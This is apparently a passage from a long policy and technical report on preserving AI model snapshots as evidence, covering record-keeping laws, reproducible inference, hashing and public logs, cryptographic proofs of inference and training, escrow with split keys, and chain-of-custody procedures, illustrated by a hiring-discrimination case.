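California's employment rules come closer to what the rejected applicant needs. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with one year for hiring records under the general federal rule. The data include applicants' submissions, the system's decisions, and any data used to customise the system for that employer. The state's civil rights agency can investigate an employer, and an applicant who sues can ask for the data in discovery.

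With four years of decisions, an expert could compare men's and women's approval rates each month and might see the gap narrow after a retraining. But the rule does not mention the trained model, so the expert could not change the sex on one application and see whether the decision changed. The employer may also have rented the tool and never had the weights.

New York City requires less. An employer has to publish a summary of its latest bias audit and keep it online until six months after last using the tool.

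### What federal prosecutors will ask

The federal government has no comparable law for AI developers in general. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to the strongest models before release, but taking part is voluntary. Letting officials test a model does not create a legal duty for the developer to keep the version they tested.

On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess how well companies that develop or use AI comply with the law. The guidance, a memorandum from Attorney General Todd Blanche, asks prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and warned about, and of what the AI system itself did (Robinson, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, 2026).

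Robinson gives the example of an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, with no employee involved. If the deal led to a federal investigation, prosecutors might ask whether independent staff could reconstruct what the agent did across the company's systems and those of other firms. They might also ask whether the company could preserve the evidence once the investigation began.

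One of the memorandum's examples is zero data retention, in which the supplier of an AI model does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Companies often choose it for good reasons, such as protecting confidential information. Prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence.

The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations", according to its cover page (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It doesn't require any particular way of keeping records. Its influence comes from prosecutors' discretion. They consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges, and they may give the company credit for a sound programme even if it failed to prevent a crime. Robinson adds that weak controls alone do not prove criminal intent under most statutes.

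For the overnight order, good logs would probably be enough. They would show what the agent read, which tools it used and what it sent, while a saved copy of the model might act differently if run again. A discrimination claim is different because the applicant already knows what the tool decided. She needs to know what it would have decided if she had been a man, and the only direct way to find out is to run the model. The memorandum would not help her, since it guides prosecutors and creates no rights for private claimants.

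### The copy that no rule requires

Suppose the hiring company operates in France in 2028 and its tool is new enough to fall under the high-risk duties. The tool rejects the woman in March, and the company retrains it in April. The company must keep the documentation until 2038 and the March logs until at least September. The national authority can obtain both and inspect the training data. But the company can overwrite the March weights without breaking any of these record-keeping duties.

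A retention order comes closest to requiring developers to keep a runnable copy of a model, but the regulator has to issue it before the developer deletes the copy. The Commission could act quickly on Grok because the images were public and obviously harmful. Bias in hiring is much harder to see because each applicant knows only about their own rejection. The pattern may emerge only when someone compares hundreds of rejections, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

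Requiring developers to keep everything would create problems. Large models take up a lot of storage, thieves may want to steal a stored model with dangerous abilities, and old weights may contain personal data that the company has promised to remove. A duty to keep only the versions that a developer releases or submits for an audit would reduce these problems, because developers could still delete the many experimental versions that nobody outside the company has used. Lawmakers would also have to specify what a complete copy contains, since the weights alone may not reproduce the answers that people received.

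## What must a model snapshot contain, and how can it be shown to be unaltered?

The rejected applicant's expert needs a copy of the March tool that returns the decision she received when given her application, which requires more than a file of weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the evidence that an investigator might collect after an AI system causes harm, from the training data to the memory of the chips that ran the model. The table covers the parts that a developer can copy on a given day.

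| Part of the snapshot | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Put any new case to the old model |
| System prompt | Tell whether the standing instructions caused a bias or a refusal |
| Filters | Tell which answers the system blocked before users saw them |
| Routing rules | Tell which of several models answered a particular user |
| Tools and their permissions | Work out what the system was able to do, such as placing an order |
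| Retrieval data (the documents the system searched) | Trace a wrong answer to a false document |
| Inference code (the software that runs the weights) | Run the weights at all, or run them as the developer did |
| Sampling settings | Repeat the random choices behind an answer |
| Training-data manifest (a list of every file used in training) | Check whether a disputed document was in the training data |
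| Training log | Find out when the developer retrained the model, and on what |

Leaving a small part out of a snapshot can make the rest misleading. Suppose the hiring tool runs on a chatbot model with a system prompt, a few kilobytes long, that tells it to prefer applicants without career gaps. That instruction might count against women who took time off to raise children, but an expert who ran the weights without the prompt might find no bias.

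Other parts keep changing while the system runs. A tool that looks up a share price will return a different price tomorrow, and the market it draws on can't be archived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The calculations in a chip's memory disappear first, sometimes before the next request. The full text the model received, including any documents it retrieved, is lost soon afterwards unless the developer logs it. Weights and training data last longest but are the hardest for outsiders to access.

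A snapshot therefore needs a log to go with it. To replay the financial assistant's bad advice, an investigator would need a copy of the assistant and a record of the client's messages, the documents the assistant found and the results its tools returned. For a simple hiring tool, the job application and the version number may be enough.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, favoring more likely tokens. The software generates this randomness from a number called a seed, so an expert with the seed and the sampling settings should be able to reproduce its choices. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, without any randomness. But *DiFR* reports that when researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times at that setting, they got 80 different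 answers.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. AI chips keep more figures, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order may change with the batch size, which depends on how many other requests the server is handling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls changing batch sizes the largest source of the problem. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

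Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the main calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order. Qwen3-235B then gave the same answer in all 1,000 runs. In the lab's speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) found in a test that a single request needing a repeatable answer slowed a whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating tokens the fast way, checking them with a repeatable calculation, and discarding them from the point where the two disagree.

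*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast calculations but pads every batch to the same size, so that the order of addition doesn't change. One step of generation took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with the rewritten calculations and 32.6 with padding. In tests of the method, three large models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, each answered 32 prompts one at a time and then all together, and every answer matched. The answers were at most eight tokens long, but the paper gives a mathematical argument that the result holds for longer ones.

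Zhao and colleagues also ran the *LLM-42* method on other models to measure how often rounding matters. The method had to discard 18% of the tokens from an 8-billion-weight model and 45% from a 30-billion-weight "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. They suspect that a small rounding difference can send a token to different sub-networks, which changes the calculation much more than the rounding difference alone would.

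The guarantee of identical answers holds only on the same type of chip, with the same software, number format and division of the model between chips, so a snapshot should record all of these. Ten years later the chips may be hard to find, and an expert who uses newer ones may get slightly different answers from the same files.

The slowdown hardly matters in an audit, since an expert replaying one application can have the server to herself. She can get the same answer from the snapshot every time, but it may differ from the one the applicant received in March, depending on how the company ran the tool then. If the tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone below 60, rounding could change the decision only for someone whose score was extremely close to 60. A chatbot's advice is less stable, so the expert would have to run the client's question many times and report how often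 the bad advice came up.

### What the copies cost

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so a developer that saved a copy every week would have 104 terabytes after a year. Large cloud companies have charged about $1 a month per terabyte for their slowest archive storage, where a customer may wait hours for a file. At that price, storing the year's copies costs about $1,250 a year, or $12,500 for the ten years that the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep documentation on high-risk systems. Storing a second set elsewhere would double the bill. Even at ten times the price, this is very little for a company that can afford to train such a model.

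Logs of a popular service take up about as much space. If each conversation that OpenAI kept took 5 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words, 20 billion of them would fill 100 terabytes.

Training text is also compact. Twenty trillion tokens take 80 terabytes at about four bytes each, and the developer needs to keep only one copy. Images and video take far more space. The checkpoints from training may be the largest item, because 500 copies of a trillion weights take 1,000 terabytes. To be able to resume training exactly from each checkpoint, the developer must also save the running averages that the training software uses, which can make the checkpoints several times larger.

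Storage is therefore a weak excuse for deleting a version that the public has used. Running the old version is harder than storing it, because the expert would need AI chips with more than 2 terabytes of combined memory just to load the trillion weights, and few expert witnesses own such a machine.

### Registering a snapshot

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. No published technique can make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Otherwise the developer, who creates the file, could prepare a harmless model with the same hash in advance and substitute it for the real one. A cautious registry would record hashes from two unrelated methods in case someone breaks one of them.

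Suppose the hiring company releases a new version of its tool on 1 March 2027 and wants to be able to prove later what that version contained.

1. The company puts the weights, prompt, filters, code, settings and training records in a folder. It hashes each file, lists the codes, and hashes the list. The final code stands for the whole folder.
2. It sends the final code to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
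3. It enters the signed code in a public log that allows additions but no changes.
4. It deposits the folder with a third party.

In March 2028 an auditor hashes the deposited folder in the same way and compares the result with the entry in the log.

The hash alone would not show that the folder is unaltered, because the company could change the folder in June, calculate a new hash, and say that the hash dated from March. The timestamp prevents this as long as the service is honest and nobody steals its key. But the company could still obtain timestamps for five different folders on release day, keep them all private, and produce whichever one suited it a year later. A public log would show all five entries, and the company would have to explain why one release had five versions.

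The log protects its own history by linking the entries. If H is the hash method, the code after entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

Changing entry 50 would change *h*₅₀ and every code after it, so anyone who had saved a later code could detect the change. The operator might show one version of the log to the company and another to the auditor, so several independent parties need to save the codes and compare them.

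If the hashes match, nothing in the folder has been changed, added or removed since the company registered it on 1 March. A mismatch shows that something has changed but not why. For example, a failing disk or a dishonest employee could have altered a file. If the company had hashed the weights in one-gigabyte pieces, the auditor could find the damaged pieces and replace them from a second copy.

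The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the company can publish it without giving away a trade secret. If a system prompt is short, though, a competitor could guess the wording and check each guess against the hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Registered hashes could also have simplified the dispute over whether OpenAI's recovered copies of Books1 and Books2 are complete. If OpenAI had registered a manifest with a hash for every file when it trained GPT-3, an expert could have checked the recovered copies against it and identified any missing files.

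Even if the hash matches, the company may have registered one version of the model and run another on its public service. It may also have put false records in the folder on the first day, such as a training log that omits a disputed file. The hash would still match, because it only shows whether the files have changed since then.

### Showing that the registered version answered users

Customers cannot see which version of a model answers them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not fit the published weights. Dishonesty could explain such mismatches, but so could a provider's ordinary operations. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), these operations can change what runs under a model's name while the provider believes nothing has changed.

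An auditor who has the snapshot and the logs can use them to rerun some of the logged questions. Rounding differences will change a few tokens, but if the auditor also has the seed, most should match the log. *DiFR* uses this to detect changes in how a provider runs a model, without extra work for the provider. With only 300 tokens of output, it detected almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) when a provider had rounded the weights to four bits to save money.

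This check depends on accurate logs. A developer could secretly run the deposited version and log its answers in place of the real ones. To prevent that, the developer could register a hash of each day's log in the public log, or the auditor could start from users' own saved copies of answers.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to go further and offer "model version attestation", a dated, checkable link between an answer and the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. The financial firm's client, for example, might receive a signed receipt with each piece of advice, containing hashes of the question and answer and the registered code of the version in use. They describe this as a missing tool and have not built one, so there are no measurements of its overhead or of the largest model it can handle. They think the logging rules in the EU's AI Act point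 towards it, although the Act does not define it.

A signed receipt commits the developer to one account before any dispute begins, although, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, it is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. If the client later sues and the version named on the receipt never gives that advice, the developer will find it hard to explain the receipt it signed. A receipt takes almost no resources to produce, so it is a sensible first step even where stronger proof is possible.

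Secure hardware can produce the signature instead of the developer. Some AI chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's operator cannot read or change. When the developer loads the model, the chip calculates a hash of the code and weights and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor compares this hash with the registered one. The program in the sealed area can then sign every answer it gives.

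The chip runs the model normally, so hardware attestation adds far less computation than a mathematical proof and should work for any model that fits on suitable chips. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's secret keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from clues such as timing. Song adds that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The signature also covers only what ran inside the sealed area. If the filter runs on another computer, the developer could change it without affecting the signature.

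### Proving an answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. To use one with an AI model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the model on a customer's question and computes a proof that the committed weights give the answer. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

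Until recently, cryptographic proofs of a model's calculations were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one calculation by a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method commits to the calculation in about 6 milliseconds but reveals only a sample of it for checking, so most of the calculation goes unexamined. Three systems from November 2026 build on this idea.

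| System | Largest model | Overhead | Main weakness for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 400.7 billion weights | About 71 to 93 times the normal time to process the text | Does not check random sampling |
| Sable | About 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time | Repeated proofs would reveal secret weights |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion weights, with partial tests up to 30 billion | 450 seconds for the 0.6-billion-weight model | By default, tolerates errors in just under half the work |

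Anthropic has released FlashProve as open source (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). It works on up to 1,024 tokens at a time. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), FlashProve's standard proof covers only the most likely next token, and if someone cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply. Solberg's system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, where the reply stops, and any random choices. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, takes up about 135 megabytes, and can be checked on one processor core in 19 seconds. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

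A deeper problem with both FlashProve and Sable is that their proofs require exact arithmetic, so they replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard collection of text, Sable's version of one model picked the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The whole-number versions can still perform well, and two of Sable's scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But because they are different models, a developer has to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Otherwise, its proofs will cover the outputs of a model that nobody used.

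FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking the original model's arithmetic, within a margin for rounding, on a random sample of the work. Its commitment covers the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule as well as the weights, which suits a snapshot of a whole system. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the work is wrong, the chance that all 105 checks miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The odds need to be this low because a dishonest developer could keep redoing the proof in private until the checks happened to fall only on good work. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which together have less than a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success. The system makes 105 checks on each of three kinds of work, or 315 in all. At this default setting, a developer could still replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes 2,073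 checks in all and about 6.6 times the resources per proof.

An auditor does not need a proof for every answer. If the developer secretly used another model for a share *r* of its answers, then *n* answers picked at random will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

When *r* is 1%, checking 500 answers gives a 99.3% chance of finding at least one from the wrong model. At Sable's price, 500 proofs would cost $32, though proofs for a larger model would cost more. The developer must have registered its answers before the auditor picks which ones to check. Otherwise, it could run the right model afterwards and prove that answer instead.

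Cryptographic proofs are most useful when no outsider is allowed to hold the weights. A trusted auditor who already has the snapshot can check much the same thing by rerunning the logged questions with ordinary software. Godinot and colleagues also note that cryptographic audits usually require the developer's active cooperation. A court cannot obtain a proof of the March decision if the company never committed to its March weights and has since overwritten them.

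### Showing how the developer trained the model

A proof that the registered weights produced an answer does not show what data they were trained on. To find that out, an auditor has to check the training records. Researchers began working on such checks to settle who owned a model.

Proof-of-learning, which dates from 2021, has the owner save the weights at intervals during training, along with the order of the data. To check the record, a verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give the measure as

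error = ‖Ŵ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖),

where W₁ and W₂ are two successive copies in the record, Ŵ is the verifier's result, and the bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. An error near zero means that the repeated training landed close to the recorded copy, compared with how far the weights moved. The verifier has to accept a small error because of the hardware noise described earlier. Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier checks only some of the intervals.

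The method assumes that a cheater will spend less computing power than the original training took. That is reasonable for a thief who claims someone else's model to avoid training one, but less so for a developer that has already paid for the training and wants to hide part of the data. Later researchers showed that a false training history could pass the original checks if its maker controlled the starting point or the data, or joined two training runs.

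Choi and colleagues set out to catch cheats with any realistic amount of computing power. Their proof of training data works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed.
2. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data.
3. The developer trains the model, saving the weights at intervals, and later gives the verifier the data, the code and the saved copies.
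4. The verifier recalculates the seed, confirms the starting weights, and tests whether each saved copy shows signs of having just seen the data that the record puts before it.
5. The verifier repeats the training for any interval that looks suspicious.

The first two steps make it much harder to rewrite the record later. If a developer removes one document, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the order of the remaining training data. A forger therefore can't simply swap the document for a harmless one that has the same effect on the weights.

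The fourth step uses the fact that a model predicts a text best just after training on it. The verifier subtracts the model's prediction error on the text from its average error on texts it has never seen. In an accurate record, this difference rises sharply at the first copy of the model saved after training on the text. Testing 1% of the data this way took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training intervals.

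The verifier needs hardware similar enough to repeat parts of the training, and the developer has to trust the verifier with the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and also examined public checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The memory signal was clearer in bigger models but weaker near the end of training.

Data that the developer leaves out of the record is the hardest thing to find. The memory test cannot help, because the verifier has no text to test. Repeating an interval did work when the experimenters secretly added 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more text from the programming site GitHub. But the verifier has to choose the right interval, and the GPT-2 record had 18. If only one contained hidden data and no other evidence pointed to it, a verifier who repeated two at random would have a one-in-nine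 chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, because a single book is too small an addition.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a limitation that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers become the training data, and they don't exist before training begins. Developers use reinforcement learning late in the process, including to teach models what to refuse. A developer preparing for a capability audit might well use it too, and the method would not cover that training.

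*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training to try to keep the developer's secrets, and reports results for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Proving a test on 512 tokens took 16 seconds for the smallest model and 131 seconds for the largest. The developer must first commit to the weights, which takes a little over two minutes per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model. These times are practical, but 512 tokens are a tiny sample of the trillions used to train a large model.

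Chou and colleagues observe that even a perfect proof of training would show only that the recorded training could have produced the model, and that the developer would still choose the data, the record and the model it presents. Only pre-registration, described earlier, would expose a developer that trained many models and presented the most convenient one.

Registering the training records on release day takes less work than any of these methods, and it stops the developer from secretly removing a book from the records after the author sues. The developer could have omitted every pirated book from the start, but repeating the training would be more likely to reveal such a large falsification.

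The strongest checks require an outsider to handle the files that developers most want to protect. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could hand over only hashes at first, then later supply the matching data and weights on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

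## Who should hold the snapshot, and when may it be opened?

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a snapshot, but a hash cannot restore a deleted one. If the hiring company holds the only copy of its March tool and overwrites it, the rejected applicant's expert has a 64-character code but no file to check against it. An outsider could hold a second copy, but every extra copy of a valuable or dangerous model gives thieves another target. The table compares four ways to handle this.

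| Arrangement | Theft | Loss | Collusion | Cost | Speed of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the file, outsider keeps the hash | No extra copy to steal | Developer can delete the only copy | Developer needs no accomplice | Very low | Slow if the developer resists |
| Escrow company holds an encrypted copy and its key | Thief must break into one company | Copy survives deletion by the developer | Company may want to please the developer that pays it | Storage, security and checks | Fast, unless the contract lets the developer object |
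| Regulator holds a copy | One break-in could expose many developers' models | Copy survives deletion by the developer | Officials could use the models for other purposes | Public pays for high security | Fastest |
| Escrow company holds an encrypted copy, three others hold parts of the key | Thief needs the file and two parts | Copy survives the loss of one part | Two keyholders must agree | Somewhat higher | Slower, since two keyholders must act |

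### Leaving the file with the developer

Nevada uses hashes to check slot machines. An independent laboratory tests the software that decides wins and losses, then certifies its results under penalty of perjury. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires the laboratory to report a hash of every relevant file as it will be installed, so an inspector can later compare a machine on the casino floor with the approved version. Central computers can also do such checks. The gambling regulator in Saskatchewan, Canada, covers program verification and signature calculations in SLGA's *Central Systems Slot Machine Standards* (2022).

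A Nevada manufacturer needs written approval before it changes the program, but can usually change the graphics and sound freely. Under *NRS 463.305* (2020), a Nevada statute, a casino that runs a machine with an unapproved significant change faces disciplinary action, and the state can order it to remove a machine that has lost its approval. The regulation names SHA-1 as the usual hash method. AI registries should choose a newer one, because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

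An inspector can open a slot machine and read its files, but most large AI models run on computers that the developer controls. Nevada's regulators also mainly need to know whether today's machine matches the approved one, while the rejected applicant needs the old version of the model.

Developers can afford to keep old versions. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step". Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models and the possible welfare of the models, but not the models' value as evidence. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An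 update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggested that others could take over the weights. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude says the company will try to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist, except in cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. The promise covers weights, not system prompts or filters, and outsiders have no obvious way to check that the company is keeping it. Developers that publish their weights, as Moonshot does, get much the same result without a promise, because anyone who downloaded the files can keep them.

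An outsider can check whether a developer still has a file without keeping a copy of it. On release day, the outsider's staff visit the developer and choose 120 secret random numbers. For each one, they calculate the hash of the number followed by the whole file, and leave with only the numbers and hashes. Every month for ten years, they send the developer a different one of these numbers, and the developer must return the right hash, which it can calculate only if it still has the file. The staff would discover a deletion within about a month, but they could not recover the file.

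### Giving a copy to an escrow company

California makes voting-machine vendors deposit their source code with an independent escrow company. The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* bars the use of a voting system in an election until its code is in escrow. Vendors must deposit each changed version separately before anyone votes with it, and nobody may alter a deposit after its version has been used in an election.

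Neither the escrow company nor the vendor may have a financial interest in the other, and owning the vendor's shares counts as one. State officials can inspect the storage site without notice. If the site doesn't meet the rules, they can order the escrow company to move the code within 24 hours.

Two of the rules would work badly for AI. The escrow company does not have to check what the vendor has deposited, so an AI developer could hand over an encrypted file that no key opens. The Secretary of State can audit a deposit, but only for cause, and by then the real model may be gone. The escrow company must also refuse a local election office's request for access under the escrow agreement if the vendor objects with a sworn statement that the conditions for access do not exist. An AI developer with that right could delay an audit for months. A judge should decide such objections quickly.

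Storage would add little to the cost of escrow. At the archive prices given earlier, storing a second copy of a trillion-weight model costs about $24 a year. Most of the money would go on guarding and checking the copy.

### Giving a copy to the regulator

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies voting systems in the United States, keeps its own copies. It also avoids California's problem of unchecked deposits, because a testing laboratory makes the final program itself. The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* calls this a trusted build:

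1. The laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code and hashes each part of it.
2. It erases a computer completely, installs the tools that turn source code into a working program, and hashes the result. The manufacturer may watch.
3. It confirms that neither the code nor the tools have changed, then builds the program and hashes that too.
4. It installs the program on the voting system it is testing.
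5. It sends the EAC the code, the program, the storage drive from the computer that built it, the hashes and instructions for building it again.

The deposit includes a description of the hardware, since voting systems often have to work for well over a decade. The manufacturer must also supply a tool that lets election officials check that their machines match the certified version.

If the stored tools no longer match their hashes when the manufacturer submits an update, the laboratory has to rebuild them from scratch. An unauthorised change to a certified system voids its certification. The EAC can also revoke a certification after investigating and giving the manufacturer a chance to fix the problem.

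A laboratory can rebuild a voting program from its source code, but it cannot recreate a large AI model's weights so easily. The closest equivalent is for the custodian's own staff to copy the weights from the servers that answer the public. AI models also change much faster than voting systems. In January 2026, the EAC individually approved a minor change to the ClearVote 2.5 voting system. A company that updates its chatbot every week could hardly wait for approval each time, so an AI rule should require the company to deposit a snapshot with each update but not to get permission first.

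A regulator that holds the snapshot can start testing at once. But if the regulator later brings a case against the developer, it will have had sole control of the evidence, and the developer will ask whether anyone altered it.

### Splitting the key

Encryption lets one party store a file without being able to read it, and the parties can also divide the key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, each keyholder gets a different point on a line:

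share number *x* = key + (slope × *x*)

If the key is 1,234 and the randomly chosen slope is 166, the three shares are 1,400, 1,566 and 1,732. Any two keyholders can use their shares to work out the slope and then the key. One keyholder alone cannot, because any key could produce that share with some slope. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

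The number of shares needed to open the file affects the risk of both theft and loss. Suppose that over ten years each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can open the file | Chance that thieves get the key |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
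| All three | 14.3% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three shares gives the best protection against theft, but it would let the developer block an audit by claiming to have lost its own. Requiring two of the three seems better. The developer, the regulator and a court-appointed trustee could each hold a share, while the escrow company stores the encrypted file and holds none. The regulator and the trustee could open the file if the developer refused, but the regulator could not open it alone. The risks would be higher than those in the table if all three holders used the same security software, since one flaw could then expose every share.

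Anti-doping rules give the party being tested a further protection. A collector divides an athlete's urine between two bottles, A and B, and the athlete sees both sealed. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in bottle A, the athlete can demand a test of bottle B and be present when the laboratory opens it. If bottle B does not confirm the result, the case based on that result fails.

A second encrypted copy at another site would give an AI developer similar protection against a careless or dishonest custodian. It would not help if the custodian had copied the wrong version, because both copies would be wrong. Secrecy also matters more than it does with urine samples, because a stolen model may be very valuable to a competitor.

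Split keys with two copies are worth the trouble for a large general-purpose model, but ordinary escrow with a checked deposit would probably be enough for a hiring company's simple scoring tool.

### When to take the snapshot

A snapshot taken after the auditor gives notice may be a perfect copy of a model that the developer has already retrained. The developer therefore has to deposit each version on release, before anyone has said which version or answers will matter.

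An early copy of a Moscow laboratory's database helped anti-doping investigators detect tampering. A whistleblower gave the copy to the World Anti-Doping Agency in 2017. When the agency's investigators obtained the laboratory's own copy in January 2019, they compared the two and found that someone had deleted and altered records. The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled in 2020 that Russia's anti-doping agency had failed to provide authentic data.

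The other events in the table are still useful for preserving logs and documents that change too often for a release-day snapshot to cover.

| Event | What to save |
|---|---|
| Release | The complete snapshot |
| Update | Every file that has changed |
| Notice of an audit | Current logs, retrieved documents and routing rules, plus a list of all earlier versions |
| Serious incident | Whatever the system was processing, then its logs, then anything missing from the registered snapshot |
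| Complaint | The person's inputs and results, and the record of which version handled them |

A rule that covered only "material" updates would invite arguments about what is material. Nevada can separate a slot machine's program from its artwork, but that kind of line is harder to draw for an AI system, where one new sentence in a system prompt can change whom a hiring tool rejects. A simpler rule would require a new registry entry whenever the hash of any file that affects answers changes. If only the prompt changed, the developer wouldn't have to deposit the weights again. Documents that change throughout the day would need a daily copy.

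Preserving the old version doesn't have to delay repairs. The Nevada Gaming Commission lets its regulator orally approve an emergency change to prevent cheating or a malfunction, as long as the manufacturer files a written request within 15 days. An AI developer could act even faster, because the registry would already have the old version. If it didn't, copying 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about half an hour.

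### From capture to return

The chain of custody is the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. For ordinary digital evidence, investigators hash the material when they collect it, store it where nobody can alter it and log every transfer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find a useful foundation in existing guidance, including the international standard ISO/IEC 27037 and the US government's NIST SP 800-86, but note that it does not describe weights, prompts or retrieved documents in detail. For the hiring tool, a suitable procedure might run like this:

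1. **Capture.** The custodian's technician copies the files from the servers that are handling applications, while a company engineer watches. After an incident, the technician starts with whatever will disappear soonest, an order that Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt from RFC 3227, a guide to collecting computer evidence.
2. **Registration.** Before the copy leaves the room, both people hash it and sign a record of the time, place, version and equipment. They enter the hash in the public log.
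3. **Trial opening.** They encrypt the copy and split the key, then use two of the shares to open it. They run 100 recent applications through it and compare the decisions with the company's logs. This shows that the key works and makes it much harder to deposit a different model.
4. **Storage.** Couriers take encrypted copies to two sites. Everyone who hands over or receives a copy signs for it.
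5. **Opening.** When a judge orders a test, two keyholders unlock a working copy on a computer with no outside connection. The custodian checks its hash, and the stored copies stay sealed.
6. **Supervised testing.** The applicant's expert runs the tests. The custodian records every question, answer, setting and software version. A company representative may attend but does not see the questions beforehand.
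7. **Return.** The custodian gives both sides the same signed results and erases the working copy. It then encrypts the stored copies with a new key, because two keyholders have now seen the old one.

### What one gap does to the proof

Suppose the technician copies the March tool on a Friday, but nobody hashes the copy until Monday or records where the drive was kept over the weekend. The hash can then show only that the file has not changed since Monday. The company can challenge a finding of bias by suggesting that someone altered the weights over the weekend, and the applicant can challenge a finding of no bias by suggesting that the company swapped the drive.

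To use the test results, the applicant has to establish four things: that the copy came from the live system, that nobody changed it before registration, that the custodian later opened the same file, and that the expert's results came from it. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

If the weekend gap makes the second no better than a coin toss, the chance falls to

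0.95³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.43,

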